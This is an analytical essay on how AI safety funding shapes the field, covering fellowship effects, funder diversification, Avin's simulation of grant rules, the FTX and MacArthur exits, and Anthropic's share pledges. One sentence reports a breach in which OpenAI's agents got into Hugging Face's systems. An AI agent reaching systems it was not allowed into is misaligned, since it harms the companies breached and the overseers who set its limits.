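A year later, the fellows' average is 16 points higher than that of the rejected applicants. But the gap was already 12 points when they applied, so most of it comes from selection. Among applicants near the line, there was no gap at first and a 3-point gap a year later, so the best estimate of the fellowship's influence is 3 points. The gap between the full groups grew by 4 points. The other point could mean that the fellowship has more effect on the strongest applicants, or that the full groups would have drifted apart anyway.

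Surveying only the fellows would have been misleading. Their average estimate rose by 6 points, but estimates also rose by 2 points among people who never attended, perhaps because of news about AI.

An effect this small is hard to detect. If individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 10 points, a study would need about 175 people on each side of the line for an 80% chance of finding a real 3-point effect. A programme the size of MATS might have 30 people close enough to the line on each side in each cohort, so the study would need six cohorts, or two years at three cohorts a year.

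Some people just below the line would join another fellowship. If 40% of them did and it influenced them just as much, the 3-point gap would understate the effect, which would be 5 points (3 ÷ 0.6).

MATS mentors choose their own fellows, so the program has no single admission cutoff. In summer 2023, acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 31% depending on the mentor. Researchers would therefore have to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the next person on that mentor's list. This would be more work, but it could also show whether fellows move towards their own mentor's opinions or towards the average opinion in the field.

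If applicants suspect that their views on AI risk affect admission, they may give the survey answers they think the assessors want, and the starting figures will be wrong. MATS could keep the answers from assessors, as it did with fellows' conversations with coaches.

Researchers could make a similar comparison for funders by following groups that change their main funder alongside similar groups that keep theirs, and recording what staff believe in private, what they study and what they publish. If a group criticises its old funder much more after leaving, while its staff's private opinions stay the same, it had probably kept quiet because it depended on the funding. If its topics change but its staff's beliefs don't, funding has shaped what it studies. If private beliefs move towards those of the new funder only after the grant begins, this suggests influence rather than selection.

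Funders choose whom to drop, which makes it hard to tell how losing a grant changes what people say. Good Ventures left certain areas partly because of their effect on its reputation, so the groups that lost money differed from those that kept it. People who have just lost a grant may also criticise the funder out of resentment.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 comes closer to a fair test because it ended grants for reasons unrelated to the grantees' opinions. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that roughly $32 million a year in AI safety grants was lost. Researchers could still compare what these grantees published before and after the collapse with what groups with other funders published over the same period. This would show changes in topics and public statements, but not in what the staff privately believed.

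## What happens when more funders arrive

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and its founders and many of its staff have promised to give away a large part of theirs. If even a tiny fraction of that money went to AI safety, Coefficient Giving would no longer provide most of the field's funding. Whether groups that share a funder would then lose their ties depends on what created those ties and on who chooses the new grants.

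### More money, more donors, more decisions

Imagine a field that lives on $100 million a year from one donor, whose foundation picks every grant. Three things could happen to it:

- **More money.** The donor starts giving $200 million. Groups can hire more people, but the foundation still picks every grant.
- **More donors.** Twenty new donors give $5 million each and follow the foundation's advice. The field could now survive the loss of any one of them, and would keep half its budget if the original donor left. A group that the foundation dislikes still gets nothing.
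- **More decisions.** The original donor lets someone with different views allocate half of the $100 million. The field has no more money and no more donors, but a group that the foundation turns down can now try elsewhere.

Diversification here means growth in the number of funders that decide independently, so only the last change counts. Diversification matters most to groups with unusual ideas. Suppose any given funder has a 20% chance of approving a good but odd proposal. If five funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 67%, but the chance is still 20% if all five follow the same adviser.

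More funders also make bad proposals more likely to be funded. If each of five independent funders has a 5% chance of backing a clumsy lobbying campaign, the campaign has a 23% chance of going ahead, and it could do harm that the funders who rejected it cannot undo. Diversification is therefore safer for small research projects than for politics.

### What each explanation predicts

An interpretability group and a governance institute might both depend on Coefficient Giving, rent desks in the same building and sign the same open letters. A new funder might then take over the interpretability group's budget.

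The signs would be much the same as if Coefficient Giving had closed. If patronage had kept the two groups together, they would drift apart. If they shared beliefs, they would keep cooperating, even when it went against their own interests. If an earlier funder had influenced those beliefs, the same people's opinions might start to change again.

If selection explains why the two groups think alike, a new funder would change little at first, because the current staff would keep their views. After a few years of hiring, the effect would depend on whom the new funder favoured. If it favoured the same kinds of people as Coefficient Giving, the two groups would stay as alike as before. If it favoured different people, hiring would gradually fill the interpretability group with people who disagreed with the institute, without anyone changing their mind.

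Timing would help to tell these explanations apart, since the effects of patronage should appear within a grant cycle or two and those of selection over several cohorts of new staff. But continued cooperation would be weak evidence of shared belief if the new funder also paid for the groups' office space. Groups can also drift apart for ordinary reasons. For example, a group that grows from ten people to sixty needs fewer outside collaborators.

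### A model of one central funder

Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* presents a computer model of how a central funder's method of choosing projects affects what a field discovers. Avin was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but the model is about science in general.

The program represents the field as an "epistemic landscape", a grid whose squares are possible research projects. Neighbouring squares are similar projects, and the height of a square is the value of the result. The program scatters hills over the grid at random, then places one researcher for every 200 squares. Each researcher has a grant lasting two to seven years. When the grant ends, the program adds the height of their square to the field's running total, and they apply to move to the highest square next to them. Newcomers apply to work on squares picked at random. Every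 year the funder awards as many grants as have just finished.

Avin compared five ways of choosing:

| Rule | Who gets the grants |
|---|---|
| Peer review | The highest projects among those similar enough to earlier work for reviewers to judge |
| Past funding | The original researchers, for ever |
| Lottery | Applicants drawn at random |
| Triage | Half by peer review among familiar projects, half by lottery among unfamiliar ones |
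| Perfect foresight | The highest projects, including those no real reviewer could judge |

The limit on what reviewers can judge causes most of the results. In the standard version, they can assess projects up to two squares away from one already started. Each researcher therefore lets reviewers assess at most 21 squares, and with one researcher per 200 squares, reviewers can at first assess about a tenth of the landscape. Most newcomers propose something outside that area and get rejected whatever its merit. Avin based the limit partly on a study of real grant reviews, in which scores fell steeply once more than 70% of a proposal's key terms were new.

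Heights also change as people work. A finished project's square drops to zero, because nobody can discover the same thing twice. A major discovery lowers the value of similar projects and raises a new hill elsewhere at random.

Avin simulated 50 years per run and averaged five runs for each setting. On grids of 100 by 100 squares or more, the lottery and triage both clearly beat peer review. With all three kinds of change switched on, both did about as well as perfect foresight on large grids. The ground near earlier work gets used up while new hills appear far away, and a lottery sends people to those hills by chance. Choosing people by past funding did poorly because the ground near their earlier work was used up.

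Randomness loses its advantage on small grids, where there is less to explore. Its advantage also shrinks when reviewers can see further. The lottery performed best when they could judge projects two or three squares away, and triage still did slightly better than peer review at four or five. Peer review let through fewer worthless projects, which would appeal to a cautious funder, but this benefit disappeared once discoveries could open new hills.

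AI safety probably resembles the large, changing grid. Each generation of models creates problems that nobody could have studied before, and possible projects range from proofs about agents to treaties on chips. This is a reason to fund some projects outside the reviewers' field of view.

The model has only one funder, so it doesn't test whether several would do better, but it suggests that they would if they knew different parts of the landscape. Ten funders who consult the same reviewers can all judge only the same tenth of it, and would behave much like one. If each knew a different tenth, together they could judge all of it. If their knowledge overlapped only by chance, they could judge about 65%. Several funders with different contacts might get some of the lottery's benefit without picking anyone at random. This possibility also fits the finding by Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto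 that a second funder who chose at random largely offset a biased one.

The model leaves out a good deal, however. It assumes that all researchers are equally able, that every project succeeds and that experience doesn't matter, all of which make the lottery look better. No project does harm, so the model has no equivalent of the clumsy lobbying campaign. The funder only chooses among applicants, whereas AI safety grantmakers also look for founders and persuade them to start projects. The model's researchers hold no opinions, so the results concern the variety of topics in a field, not whether its members agree. Avin warns against basing policy on a single idealised model.

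### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety briefly had a large new funder in the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other work on the long-term future. By the end of June it had committed about $130 million.

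The fund brought in some new decision-makers by giving budgets to roughly a hundred outsiders, who could recommend grants on their own judgement. But its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had come from Open Philanthropy, and most of the people involved belonged to the same movement as Open Philanthropy's staff. The fund added a lot of money and one group of donors, but not as much independent judgement.

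The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Grantees lost money they had counted on, and some had to return what they had already received. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, paid back nearly $27 million. One effective altruist recalls that people who had been working to earn money for donations quit their jobs, founded AI safety groups, and then had to compete with more people for the same amount of money as before. That person guessed that hundreds of people might have made similar career sacrifices, but nobody seems to have counted.

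Open Philanthropy paused most of its new grants for work on the long-term future and said it would have to raise its standards, because so many more groups now needed its money. The arrival of a second big funder had therefore made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

The episode is a poor test of the three explanations. Nine months is too short for a funder's preferences to change who works in a field. Former FTX grantees were also soon applying to Open Philanthropy, so we can't tell whether they would have cooperated without a shared funder.

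Anthropic's money carries a different risk. Transformer quotes Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, who expects that nobody could reclaim gifts of honestly earned shares even if the AI industry collapsed. But a collapse would stop the next year's gifts, and a group that had hired people expecting those gifts would be in much the same position as the FTX grantees.

### MacArthur and nuclear security

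Nuclear security is a slower example. The US-based MacArthur Foundation had funded arms control research since the 1980s and had become the field's biggest private funder. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field, after an outside review found no clear path to its goal for the world's stocks of nuclear weapons material. It made its final grants over the next two years or so.

MacArthur's grantees had far more warning than FTX's, which gave them more time to plan, but no private funder of the same size took over, even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and fear of nuclear war returned to the news. The experts had worried about nuclear weapons long before they received MacArthur's grants, so losing the grants probably threatened their jobs more than their beliefs.

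Longview Philanthropy filled part of the gap with a nuclear fund. To work on it, Longview hired Carl Robichaud, who had spent more than a decade running nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, another long-standing funder of the field. This was sensible, since few people knew the field as well, but it also meant that some of the new money went through someone who had helped direct the field's earlier funding.

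### Coefficient Giving asks for company

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving published an appeal for other funders of AI safety. Coefficient Giving claimed that outside donors it advised could typically achieve two to five times as much per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning the least valuable grants Good Ventures was still willing to make.

Several of its reasons concern the source of the money. Good Ventures chooses not to fund some work that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding, such as certain conservative policy groups. As a private foundation, it also can't legally pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying, while an individual can give to either. Some grantees want less than half of their budgets to come from Good Ventures, so a dollar from another funder lets them accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

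A moderately good giving opportunity can become a very good one if an outside donation lets the group accept more money from Good Ventures. Suppose a dollar does 3 units of good at a certain group and 1 unit at the margin of Good Ventures' spending. An outside donor gives the group $1, which does 3 units of good. The group can then accept $1 more from Good Ventures, which does 3 units of good there instead of 1 elsewhere. The outside dollar has gained 3 + (3 − 1) = 5 units.

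Coefficient Giving gives no calculation for its range, and it has an interest in the answer because it wants donors to use its advice. Still, the claim is plausible, because if the largest funder avoids an area for reasons unrelated to its value, the best work there should be better than the least valuable work that funder pays for. The advantage ought to shrink as other funders move in. Coefficient Giving could show whether this is happening by publishing the figure every year.

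The appeal also compared AI safety with climate change, for which philanthropists gave $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate of their giving to AI safety in 2024. That comparison supports giving more money, but the appeal also called for others to make "new bets", which requires more independent decisions. These aims conflict when Coefficient Giving offers to put together a donor's portfolio. A donor who accepts can fund a conservative think tank that Good Ventures won't, but is unlikely to discover something that Coefficient Giving's staff have overlooked. However, the appeal also points donors to advisers outside Coefficient Giving.

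### OpenAI's foundation and government money

On paper, the OpenAI Foundation is already larger than any of these funders. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, puts the foundation's stake in OpenAI at 26%, worth about $130 billion in October 2026, and notes that the foundation can appoint the company's board.

So far, a lot of the OpenAI Foundation's money has gone to causes other than AI safety. In October it announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits to help with community services, the arts and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). A month earlier, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. AI safety is one of several subjects under "AI Resilience", the second of the foundation's three priority programmes.

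The foundation is only partly independent of Coefficient Giving, since Trefethen used to work there. Its independence from OpenAI is more doubtful. If a grantee's report lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.3 billion, several times what Manifund expects it to spend on AI safety in 2026. No grant officer at Good Ventures in 2016 had to consider a loss that large. The foundation might publish the report anyway, and its board has a duty to the public.

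Government funders don't need a particular company's shares to rise. The UK's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for researchers in universities, companies and non-profits anywhere in the world. Its funding has since passed £27 million. AI companies are among its backers, but a public body judges what to fund, which gives grantees some protection from any one company. Ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain may still prefer some findings to others.

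The fund is small next to the private ones. Its £27 million (about $36 million) is roughly what Coefficient Giving gives Redwood Research alone in a year. Governments spend much more on safety work inside public institutes, but that money does little for a non-profit looking for a second funder.

### Anthropic's shares

Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, separates the charitable money from Anthropic's flotation into several streams. They are worth very different amounts and will become available at different times. The values below use the offer price of $83 a share:

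| Source | Approximate value | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by staff | $20 billion | Mostly by mid-May 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $46 billion | No separate date |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Partly around May 2027, the rest by mid-November 2027 |

The dates come from lockups, agreements that stop insiders from selling shares after a company goes public. They last up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders. Both can end early only after the company reports certain quarterly results, so strong demand for the shares would not shorten them. Some staff got cash earlier, in February 2026, when Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares.

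The Public Benefit Fund may do little for AI safety groups. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a company to which it has committed 5% of its shares. The board can add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests uses such as large gifts to traditional non-profits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers whom AI displaces. Anthropic says most of its safety research will stay inside the company. It has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or politics, though it has separately given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

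Anthropic staff decide where their own shares go. About half take part in the company's donation programme, which adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer staff. The match gives participants control over far more money than they earned. Many will put it in donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a charity.

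Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their equity. Transformer estimated that the pledges were worth about $38 billion in March 2026, and their value had roughly tripled by November. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, timing or recipients. Rich people often give slowly, because they are busy and the choice is hard. But these seven pledged publicly while still running the company, and the philanthropy scholars Transformer interviewed mostly expect them to keep their promise.

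All these values move with the share price, which swung by more than $30 in the first three days of trading. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says the field's next wave of money depends on two AI companies going public. According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Moskovitz and Tuna also held Anthropic shares until 2025, when they moved them to a non-profit to avoid profiting personally. Chen's worry that one crash could hit several funders at once therefore applies to the new money too.

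AI safety will also have to compete for this money. Pollard describes anti-poverty and animal welfare charities preparing for it, and one founder plans to give to a US government savings scheme for children. But AI safety is such a small field that a small share of the money would make up much of its funding. The staff's pledges, the match and the founders' pledges come to about $178 billion. If other funders kept giving the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026, Anthropic's people would supply 40% of AI safety funding by giving $1.23 billion a year, or 0.7% of that $178 billion.

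### The case that this money will narrow the field

In spring 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Anthropic's donors will narrow AI safety even if every one of them means well. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Effective altruists who worried about AI went to work at AI companies, and Anthropic has made many of them rich.
2. They will give a lot of their money to AI safety groups, including those that evaluate Anthropic, and they will turn to the same few advisers.
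3. Taken together, they will favour groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's growth over groups that want to stop or restrict it.
4. Groups that depend on the money will become less able to publish findings that threaten Anthropic.
5. Nobody will notice the mistake from the results, because a catastrophe that hasn't happened can't show whose work was useful.

Therefore the field will come to hold a narrower range of views, although nobody planned it.

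#### Who the donors are

Anthropic's tie to effective altruism is well documented among its senior staff but harder to judge among the rest. Three of its best-known staff, including Dario Amodei, have signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Nearly 30 employees registered for an effective altruism conference in February 2026, more than twice as many as from the other leading AI companies combined. But that is about one in 180 of the 5,300 staff Anthropic now has.

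Some of the money will probably reach groups that evaluate Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, has written that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for possible outside reviewers. The policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A non-profit that kept donated Anthropic shares would presumably break this rule. It is less clear whether accepting cash from someone who had just sold shares would also break it.

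#### Whether they will favour friendly groups

The whole argument depends on this premise. Anthropic's staff hear the same news at work, have many of the same friends and own the same stock. A reader of the essay also observed that someone who thinks no one should build more powerful AI is unlikely to apply for a job building it. The donors could therefore tend to oppose a pause even if working at Anthropic changed nobody's mind.

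The obvious objection is that thousands of people will hold different views. Some Anthropic staff may dislike the company's revised safety policy, which critics read as dropping a commitment to pause in certain circumstances. Likewise, drug company employees do give to critics of their industry. The essay accepts this but says its argument needs only a general tendency.

If new funders tend to favor other work, campaigners' share of the field could shrink even as their budgets grow substantially. Suppose people from Anthropic gave AI safety $1.2 billion a year and only 4% of it went to groups that want binding limits on AI. Those groups would get $48 million. Even a small part of that would transform PauseAI US, which received $90,000 from one donor in 2024. But the other 96% would pay for far more researchers, reports and fellowships, and newcomers would be more likely than before to train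 with someone who assumes AI development will continue. Which effect matters more depends on whether campaigners need a minimum budget or a certain share of the conversation to be heard.

Other critics expect the money to go overwhelmingly to technical research, on the assumption that enough talent can solve alignment in a few years. They fear this would make AI companies look safe while leaving activists short of money. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a stern critic of effective altruism, is more hopeful. He told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's staff used their money to improve their own industry, because they know it better than anyone.

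#### Whether recipients will keep quiet

Safeguards exist but vary. METR refuses money from employees of frontier AI companies, and SaferAI has repeatedly marked Anthropic down despite having ties to one of its early investors. According to the essay, good behaviour now is only partial reassurance, because a group can lose the ability to criticise before it has any reason to use it. This is reasonable, but it makes the premise hard to refute. A group finishing a report and then shelving it would be a better sign of lost independence.

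Rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic may protect some criticism of each. Redwood Research, for example, investigated a breach in which OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A group that relied on donations from Anthropic's staff would have no financial reason to go easy on OpenAI, and one with a grant from OpenAI's foundation could be equally frank about Anthropic. But both groups would find it harder to argue that both companies should stop.

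Honest groups could also lose credibility. An opponent could call any of them a lobbying arm of Anthropic's shareholders, and a politician has no quick way to check. The accusation would hurt governance institutes more than interpretability researchers, whose results other people can test.

#### Whether other money will keep up

If other sources of funding grow fast enough, groups can refuse Anthropic's money or balance it with money from elsewhere. Governments are spending more, and large American foundations outside effective altruism, including Hewlett, Sloan and MacArthur, have begun to fund work on AI safety or governance. Coefficient Giving is expanding too. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot, but he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

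Even if all other funding doubled to $3.7 billion a year, Anthropic's people could, on paper, still provide 40% of the total with about 1.4% of what they have pledged. They would stay below 40% only if they chose to give less or Anthropic's share price fell.

### Too few people to choose the grants

Someone who leaves Anthropic with $20 million to give away will probably want advice, and few people are qualified to offer it. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluated AI safety grants. Manifund's staff count is higher, but it may include people in supporting jobs.

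Coefficient Giving's growth suggests that this shortage has held back spending. Its technical safety team tripled between 2024 and 2025, and its grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. Staff judged that the money did about as much good per dollar as before. If they were right, good projects had been waiting for staff to review them. However, they were assessing their own grants, and it is hard to tell within a year how useful a safety grant is.

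By 2026 Coefficient Giving expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Anthropic's people would have to give $1.23 billion to provide 40% of the funding, and moving that much would take between 12 and 41 additional grantmakers at those rates.

One occasional evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubts that the bottleneck is real. He pointed out that the fund moves millions of dollars by hiring people for a month or two to pick groups that seem good and short of money. He could immediately name five organisations that might each use another $10 million. Either the fund's method works and Coefficient Giving could copy it, or the fund is wasting its money.

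Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving replied that a good group can have a gap in its budget because it is deliberately seeking other donors, because its next project may be worth less than its last, or because it is waiting its turn to be assessed. He also said that his new staff would spend most of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes much longer than judging applications.

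Both could be right. Quick judgements may be good enough for well-known groups but useless for organisations that don't exist yet. But earlier funders are the ones who made those groups well known. If hurried donors copy the grant lists of Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, they will all be looking at the same tenth of the landscape, in Avin's terms, and hundreds of new donors will add hardly any new decisions about what to fund.

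Hiring more grantmakers at Coefficient Giving would distribute money faster, but would diversify funding less than having the same people work elsewhere. Advisers with a different view of the danger would diversify it more. Somebody who feared dictatorship more than runaway AI, or thought public opinion mattered more than research, would fund a very different set of projects. Donors may find it hard to identify such people, because they usually judge an adviser by asking someone already in the field.

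Waiting also has a drawback, because a donor who can't find a trusted adviser may leave the money where it is. In any given year, more than a third of American donor-advised accounts make no grants.

### Which predictions can already be checked

The author of the forum essay made three predictions for the next five years, which would end in 2031:

- Money from Anthropic shares will make up a dominant share of funding for AI safety non-profits, meaning more than about 40%.
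- Groups that have called for binding limits on advanced AI will grow more slowly than the field's funding as a whole.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

The author would concede the argument if more than half of the money came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

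None of the three has come true or failed yet, but the first can be given a starting point. Manifund's table for 2026 has no entry for Anthropic's staff. Some may already give through Longview or other funds that don't name their donors, so the true share may be above zero, but it is probably far below 40%. The definition of Anthropic money needs to be settled now, because Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn all invested in the company. If everything they give counted, the share would already have passed the threshold, which is absurd, since Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. Counting only the proceeds of Anthropic shares would be fairer, but outsiders would need the donors' help.

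The same ambiguity affects the conditions under which the author would concede. If Coefficient Giving counts as outside the industry, more than half the money comes from outside it today.

Anyone testing the prediction about binding limits should list the groups before the money arrives. Otherwise they could easily leave out a campaign group that did well or add one that failed. Slow growth could also have several causes. Funders may doubt these groups' competence, and private foundations can't easily pay for lobbying.

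The prediction about METR is the weakest test. METR turns down donations from the Anthropic staff who are about to become rich, so it would probably grow more slowly than evaluators that accept them, even if those staff admired METR most. If it does grow more slowly, we would learn how much METR's independence limits its growth, but very little about the donors' preferences.

Anthropic's first donations around the flotation went to a food bank, a winter shelter and other charities in the San Francisco area, which is neither what AI safety groups hoped for nor what their critics feared. These gifts are only limited evidence of where later money will go, because the company chose the recipients and its staff may choose differently.

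The predictions about cooperation will take even longer to test. Researchers could count the papers that pairs of groups funded by Coefficient Giving write together, the letters they both sign and the offices they share, then see whether these counts fall when one group moves to Anthropic's donors. They would need to start by mid-May 2027, when most of Anthropic's staff will be free to sell their shares, to have a record from before the change.
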